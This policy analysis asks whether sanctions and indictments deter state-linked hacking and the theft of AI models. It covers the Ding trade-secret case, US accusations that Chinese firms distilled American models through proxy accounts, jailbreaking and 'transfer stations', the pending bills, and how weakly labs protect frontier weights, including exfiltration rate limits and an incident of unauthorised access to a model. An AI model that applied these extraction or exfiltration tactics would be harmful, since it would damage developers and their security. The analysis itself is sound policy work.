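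In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had argued that Ding meant to help two state-controlled organisations, and had pointed to his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But the judge saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone who did, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge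 describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500. The prison term is about a quarter of the one Su Bin received in 2016 for organising the theft of data on military aircraft. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

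The ruling shows how hard it can be to link an insider to a state in court. An intelligence agency can publicly attribute an operation based on secret sources and with some doubt remaining, but a prosecutor has to prove the connection beyond reasonable doubt with evidence that a jury can see. A ministry that recruited an engineer through a private start-up might leave little such evidence. But Ding may have acted without any ministry's involvement.

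### Sanctions on his company and its investors

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing venture capital firm MiraclePlus, and three investment partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. Ding had cited his experience with Google's internal systems when he applied to MiraclePlus's start-up programme, and the firm gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

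The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that the State Department said it must sanction foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The act doesn't require a link to a foreign government, so the judge's ruling on espionage didn't prevent the sanctions. The act covers only thefts since 5 January 2023. Ding started copying documents eight months before that date but continued for several months after it.

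Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a blog that tracks sanctions, reproduces the Treasury's entries. Those for the three partnerships impose five measures:

- They freeze each partnership's property within American reach and ban all transactions with it, except imports of goods.
- American financial institutions may not lend it more than $10 million in any 12 months.
- It may not take part in foreign-exchange transactions under American jurisdiction.
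- Banks may not handle payments under American jurisdiction in which it has an interest.
- Americans may not buy significant amounts of its shares or debt.

The freeze makes most of the other penalties redundant, since it bars a bank from any dealings with a fund, including a $9 million loan. The United States allowed some transactions needed to wind down existing business until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

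Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the sanctions cost. Zhisuan was a young company whose founder had just received a prison sentence, so it may have had little left to lose. MiraclePlus could lose more, because the start-ups its partnerships back may hope to raise money or find customers in the United States. A sanctioned shareholder would make that harder, even if its stake is too small for the freeze to cover the start-up. Two of the partnerships are yuan funds, which suggests most of their own money comes from within China.

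In 2015 the Obama administration threatened to sanction Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets, but never did. The October sanctions applied the same idea 11 years later, but for an insider's theft and against much smaller targets than the state-owned companies on the 2015 list. The sanctions might make Chinese investors more careful about founders who boast of their former employer's technology. The Chinese state, which the United States did not accuse of the theft, lost almost nothing.

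China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" the next day and promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also said that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

Three and a half years passed between Ding's last uploads and the sanctions, a long delay even by the standards of the earlier cases. The law went unused for most of that time. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the State Department first applied it in February 2026, against the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Operation Zero trades in ways to exploit software flaws.

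### From a memorandum to a joint advisory

To distil a model, a company sends it many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights and may imitate the original well only on the kinds of task the prompts covered. The company also needs continued access to the original, so the developer can cut it off partway through, whereas a thief who has copied the weights needs nothing more from the developer.

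American AI companies made the first public accusations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all described large distillation campaigns before the White House took up the subject, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent government departments a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of campaigns to distil American models. According to Asia Times, he wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, as well as "jailbreaking" (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions).

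The memorandum contained no penalties. Kratsios promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop good defensive practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese companies, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

The first explicit threat came on 21 July, five days after Moonshot AI, one of those companies, unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Fox Business that the government would examine Chinese models for signs of stolen intellectual property. If it found theft, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

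On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. American developers restrict access from China, so the companies also allegedly used "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from.

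The agencies wrote that the companies had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker accusation than those in the earlier cases. They didn't claim that any ministry ordered, paid for or helped with the distillation, and they called even awareness only "likely". Under the British legal position, for example, awareness alone would not make a state responsible for what private companies do. The agencies therefore publicly attributed the conduct to the companies but not to China.

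The agencies published more evidence than most governments released about NotPetya, listing the American models that several of the companies had used and what the companies wanted from them, but some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions and given the dates loosely. The mistake doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent, but it is odd in a document meant to persuade other governments.

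They also asserted that distillation was the core of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. Outsiders can't check this. The Just Security analysis, written before the advisory, noted that the campaigns' scale suggested distillation was valuable to the Chinese companies, but that the public record did not show how central it was to any one of them.

### China's reply, and what followed

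China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory on 9 September as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article by Chen and Li (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation to justify acting against Chinese companies.

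The charge of double standards is only partly fair. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights under licences that allow wide use, so an American company that trains on those models' outputs may not be breaking any rule. The American complaint, by contrast, is about false accounts and broken terms of use. But breaking a website's terms is not obviously theft, and the American agencies themselves called distillation a legitimate technique in AI research.

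The United States doesn't appear to have sanctioned any of the six companies over distillation since the advisory. Some of them faced other American measures, all before the advisory.

| Company | What it allegedly did | Other US measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Distilled American models to train R1 and V3 | Officials approved an Entity List entry in 2025 but had not published it by June 2026 |
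| Moonshot AI | Used Claude Fable 5 outputs to train Kimi K3 | None known |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Distilled Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 | None known |
| StepFun | Distilled Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4 | None known |
| Z.AI | Distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 | On the Entity List since January 2025 |

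The Pentagon's list mainly keeps Alibaba from winning American military contracts, which it was unlikely to win anyway, but China still retaliated. Michigan Public's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026) reports that on 22 June China restricted exports to ten American companies and barred its government bodies from buying the products of 46 others, including parts of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, though its finance ministry gave no reason for the ban. American officials could therefore expect China to retaliate against real penalties for distillation.

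Z.AI's case is a small test of the Entity List. The Commerce Department listed the company, under its earlier name Zhipu, over alleged help to China's military. If the agencies are right, it was distilling an American model on a large scale more than a year later. The listing wasn't a response to distillation, so Z.AI had no reason to think that stopping would get it removed. But the case shows that a listed company can continue distilling, because it needs access to a website, not a shipment of American goods.

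The accusations don't seem to have driven customers away either. Chen and Li reported that Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to 6 September on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. That run began within days of the April memorandum. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and its customers may care more about price than most, so the figures are weak evidence about large companies or governments.

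### The decision not to list DeepSeek

In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and other companies to the Entity List. The Commerce Department had not published the entries by June 2026, according to *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Aaj News. Two people familiar with the matter said listings for more than 100 companies were pending. The administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Officials reportedly gave the same reason for shelving the Salt Typhoon sanctions on the MSS.

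Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, sit on the committee, according to the Reuters report (Freifeld, 2026). One source said that at least 75 of the waiting companies were Chinese firms working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. The public list shows the same pause, which makes the anonymous sources easier to believe. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that the Commerce Department added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026.

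The committee approved listing DeepSeek well before the advisory, as one of many companies that officials regarded as national security risks. The report doesn't say what the case against DeepSeek was, so the delay shouldn't be counted as the United States withholding a penalty for distillation. It is still evidence about q, the chance that a penalty follows blame, because the officials responsible for judging the risk had already agreed on the listing and it didn't happen.

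A listing might not have hurt DeepSeek much. American rules already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all Chinese buyers, so DeepSeek would mainly have lost access to less advanced goods as well, and American suppliers would have been less willing to deal with it.

### Two bills in Congress

Congress has been considering two bills that would make penalties more likely. The House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, and the Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or the BLADE Act, share most of their text. Both would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and the intermediaries that sell them access, and both would create a public list of attackers. The bills differ mainly in what happens after the list is created.

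| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Two Republicans | Two Republicans and two Democrats |
| Who leads the assessment | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Entity List | A committee votes on whether to add the company | Commerce must add the company |
| Asset freeze | The president "may" impose one | The president "shall" impose one |
| Way out | No action required | The president can waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

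Under the House bill, the Entity List vote would cover only attacks that take place after the first assessment is finished, so the six companies would not face a vote for what they have already done. The Senate bill has no such limit.

The Just Security analysis, written before the advisory, defended giving the president discretion over sanctions, as the House bill does. He could then offer to withhold sanctions if a company promised to stop, whereas an automatic penalty would leave him nothing to bargain with. The argument is good in principle, and Obama used a threat in roughly this way in 2015. But the United States also had discretion over Salt Typhoon and DeepSeek, and it chose not to act, apparently without getting any promise about hacking or distillation in return.

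Mandatory wording might help less than it seems to. The law used against Ding's company was also mandatory, but the State Department took three years to first use it, because nobody has to be punished until an official makes the required finding. The BLADE Act would partly address this by setting deadlines for the findings. A president who wanted to protect a trade truce could still sign a waiver, but he would have to explain it to Congress, which is more awkward than leaving a list unpublished.

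The bills are less useful against the theft of weights than their opening sections suggest. Both mention weights among the things attackers might acquire, but the House bill defines an attack by how someone queries a model, and a hacker can copy the weights from a server without querying the model. The Senate bill fits a break-in better because it covers "extraction", including by getting around technical access controls. But the extraction must serve to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, and lawyers could argue over whether running a stolen copy counts. The government could use its existing cyber sanctions order for a break-in.

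The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April 2026, a week after its introduction, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Sponsors introduced the BLADE Act in the Senate. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

### The rule on overseas computing

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. This rule is likely to hurt Chinese AI companies more than any other measure, though it is not formally a penalty for distillation. Earlier rules had restricted the sale of such chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The new rule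 restricts these rentals by regulating the chips' owners.

The effect could be large. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Over three years, that would mean at most three new models instead of about six, in an industry where a model can fall behind within months. But the rule may not cut off all access, since some data centres may get licences and smaller rentals may not count as "significant".

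As a deterrent to distillation, the rule has the same weakness as the 2018 tariffs. It applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything, so Moonshot could close every account it uses to query American models and still lose access to the chips it rents. The rule might even encourage distillation, because training on another model's answers can substantially reduce the computing a company needs, which matters more when chips are scarce.

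The AI companies' own defenses, by contrast, reduce the gain from distilling and mostly affect those who do it, though they can also catch honest customers. Companies can close suspicious accounts and share the signs of a campaign with each other. The three agencies also advised them to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the distiller unknowingly trains on worse data. These measures had clearly not worked well by the summer of 2026, if the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models.

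If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the blocking or the new rule caused it. Moonshot's reported forecast concerns only the loss of computing, so it isn't evidence of what blocking does. Companies with plenty of chips inside China may provide the best evidence. If they slow down too, a shortage of American model outputs would be a likelier cause than the new rule.

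## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below measures time from the discovery of each operation, except in the trade secret and AI technology cases, where it measures from the thefts. It leaves out measures imposed mainly for other reasons, such as the 2018 tariffs on China and the expulsions over the Salisbury poisoning.

| Case | Type | First official accusation | First penalty | Heaviest penalty | Who bore it | Later conduct |
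| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese trade secrets | Commercial theft | 2–6 years | 2–6 years | Criminal charges | Five army officers | Fewer army intrusions, but MSS-linked theft continued |
| Sony Pictures | Destructive | Under 4 weeks | Under 6 weeks | Asset freezes | Military intelligence, two trading companies, ten officials | Bank theft and WannaCry within three years |
| NotPetya | Destructive | 4 days (Ukraine), under 8 months (Western governments) | 8½ months | Asset freezes | The GRU and some of its officers | More destructive attacks, none as widespread |
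| SolarWinds | Espionage | Under 1 month ("likely" Russian), 4 months formally | 4 months | Limits on buying new government debt | The Russian state, slightly | New SVR campaign within six weeks |
| Exchange | Espionage | 4½ months | 4 years, 4 months | Charges and one arrest | Two alleged contract hackers | More break-ins through Microsoft products |
| Salt Typhoon | Espionage | Weeks | Under 4 months | Asset freeze | One contractor | Probable break-in at a Canadian telecoms company a month later |
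| AI technology | Insider theft and distillation | No state blamed | About 11 months | Prison and asset freezes | One engineer, his company and four investment organisations | Too early to judge |

### Who bore the penalties, and when

Most of the harm fell on individuals and small organisations. Only the limits on Russian debt directly affected a state's own finances, and the effect was small.

American officials partly chose this pattern. At a discussion of cyber sanctions held by the British defence think tank RUSI in September 2025, former US officials said they liked to name individuals because investigators can follow a person for years, even if the person's hacking group dissolves or changes its name.

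The penalties also came late. Sony was the only one of the seven cases that drew a penalty within two months. Delay weakens deterrence because the officials who approved an operation may have left their posts by the time the penalty arrives, and because people care less about penalties far in the future. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a $100 million penalty four years away is worth about $48 million today ($100 million ÷ 1.2⁴). CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* asks whether charges lose their value after a year, and whether states that expect such a delay might become more aggressive.

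The EU has been especially slow. Lausberg notes that it did not sanction hackers who attacked Estonia in 2020 until 2025. He blames the need for unanimity and governments' reluctance to share intelligence. Computer Weekly's *Effective cyber sanctions require a joined-up approach, says Rusi* singles out Hungary as obstructive, particularly over Russia.

Speed wasn't enough by itself, though. North Korea received the quickest penalty and went on to do far more damage. It was already under heavy sanctions, so its case is weak evidence of how a quick penalty would affect a state with more to lose.

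### Why China got off more lightly

The United States has sanctioned intelligence agencies of North Korea, Russia and Iran for hacking, but never China's MSS. The contrast is clearest between SolarWinds and Exchange, because the same administration dealt with both in the same year.

The Washington think tank FDD (2020) argues that the United States can act against Iran, North Korea and Russia without much fear of retaliation because their economies are weak.

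This creates a problem for deterrence. Trade gives a government something to cut off, but it also makes cutting it off more expensive. In the inequality, C (the cost of the penalty) rises with trade while q (the chance of a penalty) falls. Suppose that blame is certain and that three states differ only in how much they trade with the accuser:

- A state with almost no trade has an 80% chance of a penalty that costs it $10 million.
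- A moderate trading partner has a 30% chance of one that costs $100 million.
- A state that the accuser depends on has a 2% chance of one that costs $1 billion.

Their expected costs are $8 million, $30 million and $20 million. The moderate partner has the most reason to hold back. Of the three blamed states, Russia before 2022 was probably the closest to being a moderate partner. It received the most severe package in the table, although the package covered much more than SolarWinds.

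The damage an operation did seems to have mattered less, since even NotPetya led to little more than asset freezes.

### Albania breaks with Iran, 2022

Albania had few economic ties with Iran to protect, and in 2022 it imposed a harsher diplomatic penalty than any in the seven cases.

Hackers working for the Iranian state entered the Albanian government's network through a flaw in SharePoint about 14 months before they attacked it, according to FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022). For about a year they read and copied email. In May and June 2022 they moved further into the network and collected passwords. In July they encrypted files, and when defenders responded, the hackers began wiping disks. The government had to suspend online public services.

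The hackers left messages attacking the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group with a large base in Albania. On 18 July they claimed the attack under the name HomeLand Justice. They then ran social media polls on which stolen government documents to publish next.

On 7 September Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that Iran had "without a shadow of doubt" sponsored the cyberattack. He cut diplomatic relations and gave Iran's embassy staff 24 hours to leave, according to The Record's *US sanctions Iran intelligence agency over Albania cyberattack* (2022). A special police unit then entered the embassy, RFE/RL reported.

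Two days later the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, Esmail Khatib. The Treasury warned that foreign banks handling significant transactions for either could lose access to the American banking system. But USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Intelligence Ministry* (2022) notes that three earlier orders had already sanctioned the ministry for supporting terrorist groups and human rights abuses. As with North Korea, a new freeze on the same agency could add very little.

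Iranian hackers attacked the Albanian government again within days, using similar methods and malware. The FBI and CISA wrote that this second wave "followed closely after" the accusation and the break in relations. They gave no exact date, so the second wave may have begun before the American sanctions.

The second attack may have been revenge for the expulsions. Either way, breaking off relations did not deter Iran, and it left Albania with little else to threaten because the Iranian embassy was already closed. Threatening to close it if Iran attacked again might have worked better, but Rama would then have had to explain to Albanians why the first attack had gone unpunished.

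### Counting charges, accusations and sanctions

Seven cases are too few to support general rules, and they are all famous. Several studies cover many more, though most count what governments did without measuring whether it worked.

The best-known list of criminal charges, published by Maurer and Hinck in 2019, covers 24 American cases. The cases include 195 counts, and theft of trade secrets was the most common allegation. Only two cases concerned attacks on critical infrastructure, excluding elections, even though protecting infrastructure was supposed to be a priority. Maurer and Hinck suggest that prosecutors may worry that such charges would give other attackers a guide. Arrests were rare, though Canadian police did arrest Karim Baratov for his part in the 2014 hack of Yahoo.

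Logan (2019) counted 60 people charged with state-sponsored hacking between 2009 and 2018, 40 of them in 2018. China and Iran accounted for 24 each, Russia for 11 and North Korea for one. Prosecutors charged 12 GRU officers in July 2018, which is more than Logan's total for Russia, so Logan either used a narrower definition or made a mistake. Machtiger (2022) sorted all the public indictments by the hackers' status, their goals, their targets and the crimes charged, to suggest when the government should bring charges.

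Rupp and Paulus compared the 164 public accusations in their survey on 13 features. Only some mentioned evidence or the government's level of confidence. In some, the government told the accused state to stop or threatened further consequences. The survey covers how governments make accusations, but not what the accused states did afterwards.

Sanctions are much rarer than hacking. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* (Rusinova and Martynova, 2023) identifies at least 20 episodes of sanctions over alleged state hacking between January 2015 and August 2022, or fewer than three a year. It also cites a count of 88 suspected state operations in 2020 alone. One round of sanctions can cover several operations, so these numbers don't directly give the chance of a penalty, but it was clearly low.

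Rusinova and Martynova, who work at a Moscow university, add that espionage usually goes unsanctioned. They call the EU's 2020 sanctions over APT10's attacks on service providers the sole exception, but their own list includes at least one more, the American sanctions over SolarWinds.

Lausberg compared the EU and British sanctions regimes in March 2026. He counted 17 people and four organisations on the EU's list, just before that month's additions, and about 82 people and 13 organisations on Britain's. Britain has also targeted more of the businesses that hackers depend on, such as Media Land, a Russian company that rents servers to criminals. Lausberg thinks Britain's approach works better, but his evidence is mainly the disruption of LockBit, a criminal ransomware group, which also involved police in several countries. Britain's mission to the EU helped pay for the study.

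Both lists are far shorter than the lists of people sanctioned over Ukraine. Rusinova and Martynova cite a count of 8,330 Russian individuals listed by Western governments and Japan between February and October 2022. Some of these governments may have listed the same people, but the difference is still very large, so governments can sanction thousands of people within months when they care enough.

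### What hackers did after exposure

A student team at Columbia University's SIPA studied what happened when someone exposed or charged a hacking group. For *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), the students built a timeline for each group from public reports and checked it in interviews with people who track hackers. The paper's summary mentions nine groups but lists eight.

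| Group | Linked to | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APT1 | Chinese army (Unit 61398) | Took 153 days to return to normal after Mandiant's 2013 report; no recognisable activity after the 2014 charges |
| APT10 | MSS | Paused for 8–10 weeks after a 2017 report; disappeared after the 2018 charges |
| APT28 | GRU | Paused for about three months after charges in 2018 |
| APT29 | SVR or FSB | No clear effect |
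| Lazarus | North Korean military intelligence | Carried on |
| APT33 | Probably an Iranian contractor | Carried on |
| APT34 | Probably an Iranian contractor | Paused for 8–10 weeks after a large leak of its tools and members' identities |
| Cobalt | Criminals | Carried on |

Exposed groups therefore often lost some weeks of work, but only the two Chinese groups disappeared. The students thought China had probably moved their staff and targets to other groups. They also warned that exposure may make hackers better, because it forces them to build new tools. They concluded that exposure does too little damage to change most states' decisions.

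Nguyen's doctoral dissertation, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (2022), makes the most ambitious case for deterrence by indictment. Nguyen argues that charges work even without an arrest, because they publicly label the hackers as criminals and embarrass the state behind them. She expects this to deter some thrill-seekers and states that hack for prestige, but not people who hack for money. The decline in Chinese hacking after 2014 and North Korea's continued bank thefts fit her theory. She also cites the two Iranians behind the SamSam ransomware, whose attacks stopped immediately after prosecutors published the charges.

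The theory is hard to test because Nguyen has to infer motives from behaviour. She treats a shift by Chinese hackers from seeking prestige to seeking profit as evidence that charges deterred the first kind of hacking, though a victim who has lost files may not see this as a success. She acknowledges in the dissertation that nobody has rigorously proved that charges reduce hacking, and she classes the 2021 charges against APT40, the Hainan group, as a failure to deter.

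Nguyen also argues that imposing sanctions too early can weaken charges, because the hackers then have nothing more to fear. Albania's experience fits this argument, but it is only one case.

There seems to be no statistical study of whether a state's attacks fall after sanctions or charges for hacking. The closest is Yoo and Lee's study of export controls, which covers nearly every pair of countries from 2001 to 2020. It uses 747,716 observations, each covering one country's conduct towards another in one year. Countries under export sanctions were more likely to carry out cyber espionage against the countries that had sanctioned them. Yoo and Lee used a two-stage method meant to allow for the possibility that the spying had caused the sanctions.

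Their explanation is that a state that can't buy advanced technology has more reason to steal it. If so, trade restrictions can raise G, the gain from hacking, as well as C. But the data include only espionage that somebody discovered and traced. Countries that impose export controls, such as the United States, also tend to be good at finding hackers, which could account for part of the result.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

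Penalties might work better than these studies suggest, because outsiders don't see the operations that were deterred. If a Russian general cancelled an attack in 2019 for fear of sanctions, only a few people in Moscow would know. Observers see only the attacks that went ahead, and each looks like a failure of deterrence.

Better detection can also hide a real decline. Suppose a penalty reduces a state's operations from 100 a year to 80, while the share that security companies discover rises from 30% to 50%. Known operations would increase by a third, from 30 to 40, even though the total had fallen by a fifth.

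Governments also tend to penalise the worst offenders, which can make penalties look either less or more effective than they are. Sanctioned states will usually hack more than unsanctioned ones, so comparing the two makes sanctions look harmful. But if a government imposes a penalty after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison would make the penalty look effective.

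The public record also has gaps. CFR's *Why do states publicly attribute cyber intrusions* warns that when the same governments keep accusing the same adversaries, the public gets a distorted picture of who is hacking whom. Security companies add to the distortion because they track groups by tools and servers. If China breaks up a unit and gives its staff new tools, the companies see one group disappear and another appear, although the people and their orders may be the same.

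*Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) concludes that it remains unclear whether deterrence measures have meaningfully reduced attacks. The best available test would compare a group's attacks on the country that penalised it with its attacks on other countries, but few published studies do this. If the group stops attacking the country that penalised it but continues elsewhere, a general reorganisation is a poor explanation for the change. FireEye saw roughly this pattern in one Chinese group after 2014.

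### The case that penalties are symbolic

Sceptics can accept that the penalties have some effect and still argue that it is too small to matter to a state.

Sanctions do almost no harm to most intelligence officers and may even help their careers, since RUSI reports that Russia has sometimes praised officers whom other countries sanctioned. Military hackers also can't easily refuse orders, even after a colleague has been charged in an American court. Ministers and generals have the power to stop an operation, but they often suffer none of the consequences.

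The hackers' later conduct supports this view. In all six cases where a government blamed a state, hackers linked to that state kept hacking, often for the same agency. TechTarget cites a 2019 report by the security firm CrowdStrike, which found no sign that the states named in indictments were becoming less active. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* reports that a few groups used to shut down after exposure but now tend to switch to new servers and continue.

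Sceptics can add that weak penalties may do harm, because a state that expected expulsions and got only a press release will expect little punishment for its next operation. Maurer and Hinck, however, warn that saying nothing would make the hacking seem acceptable. A symbolic penalty can therefore be worth imposing even if it deters nobody.

### The case that penalties add up

Defenders of sanctions reply that nobody should expect a travel ban to end Russian espionage. The participants in RUSI's meeting wanted to judge sanctions by whether they make hacking slower, riskier and more expensive. One of them called the aim "toxification", meaning that banks, suppliers and partners should come to see a sanctioned hacker as too dangerous to deal with.

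Such effects can build up over time. Criminal charges leave a hacker at risk of arrest abroad for years. Xu Zewei was arrested at Milan's airport, and the United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries. Hackers can also be arrested in countries without a treaty. Nguyen describes the arrest of a wealthy Russian cybercriminal on a family holiday in one such country, the Maldives. A hacker whose travel carries a 1% risk of arrest each year has nearly a 10% risk over a decade.

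Contractors have more to lose than officers, and if enough of them quit or ask for more money, the state has to pay more for the same work. Governments have also begun to name more people at once. In July 2025, Britain sanctioned 18 GRU officers and three military intelligence units, according to Chatham House.

RUSI's participants thought these pressures affected each country differently. Sanctions had made it much harder for North Korea to turn stolen cryptocurrency into usable money, and had limited Iranian hackers' access to Western technology and banking. Sanctions had little direct effect on Chinese hackers, although the threat of wider economic measures had some influence on China in 2015.

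That is plausible, but it comes mainly from anonymous people who work on sanctions, including former officials. The evidence is also strongest where hackers need foreign money. North Korea has to sell the cryptocurrency it steals, while the MSS can use stolen information in Beijing without needing a bank.

Chinese contractors are the most important test, and the best public example, Integrity Technology Group, is discouraging. The United States, Britain and the EU all sanctioned the company, yet American investigators were still seizing its hacking tools in October 2026. A contractor paid by its own government can survive without foreign customers, and its staff can avoid arrest by staying in China. Each further sanction on the same company has less effect, so penalties can accumulate only if governments keep finding new people and companies with something to lose abroad.

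The sceptics have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether penalties stop a state from hacking. Defenders of penalties are probably right that they cause some delay and expense, but nobody has shown how much. Governments could help by publishing how much money they have frozen and which suppliers have cut off listed companies. Evidence that contractors charged their governments more after sanctions would be even better, because it would show that the state was bearing some of the cost.

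## Whether penalties of this weight would deter a detected theft of AI weights

None of the seven cases involved the weights of a frontier model, so any estimate of what would deter their theft rests partly on assumptions. The most important here is that the thief expects the victim's government to identify it and say so publicly, which puts p in the inequality close to 1. Even on that assumption, the penalties governments have imposed so far look too light to deter the theft, and they probably would be even if the stolen model were worth only a fifth of what it cost to train.

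### How well the laboratories protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale for protecting weights devised by RAND, an American research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two unnamed people gave the newspaper the ratings, which Reuters could not verify. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems.

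In its February 2026 risk report, however, Anthropic acknowledged that several kinds of attacker were "out of scope" of its protections, including state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. These insiders are staff who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. The company wrote that stopping state hackers and such insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made. Its second report, published in August, repeated the exclusion and added that no frontier developer meets the higher security standard, according to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

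A capable state could therefore probably copy the weights today if it made a serious effort. It is less clear that the victim would notice in time. Anthropic's February report lists ten controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. This matters because the weights take up several terabytes. Copying two terabytes at 100 megabits a second takes about 44 hours, while at 1 megabit a second it takes 185 days. (These speeds are only examples, since Anthropic doesn't give its real limits.)

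In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of finding out, according to ai.rud.is, and they never reached any weights. But a state that went unnoticed for two weeks might have finished copying a model's weights, and accusing it afterwards would not get them back.

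Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that to protect themselves better, they would need to cut their systems off from outside networks, control suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that this could slow the development of new models. A company that moves first may fall behind its rivals. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, the former White House cyber official, thinks the companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about risk, and that they should have to do much more.

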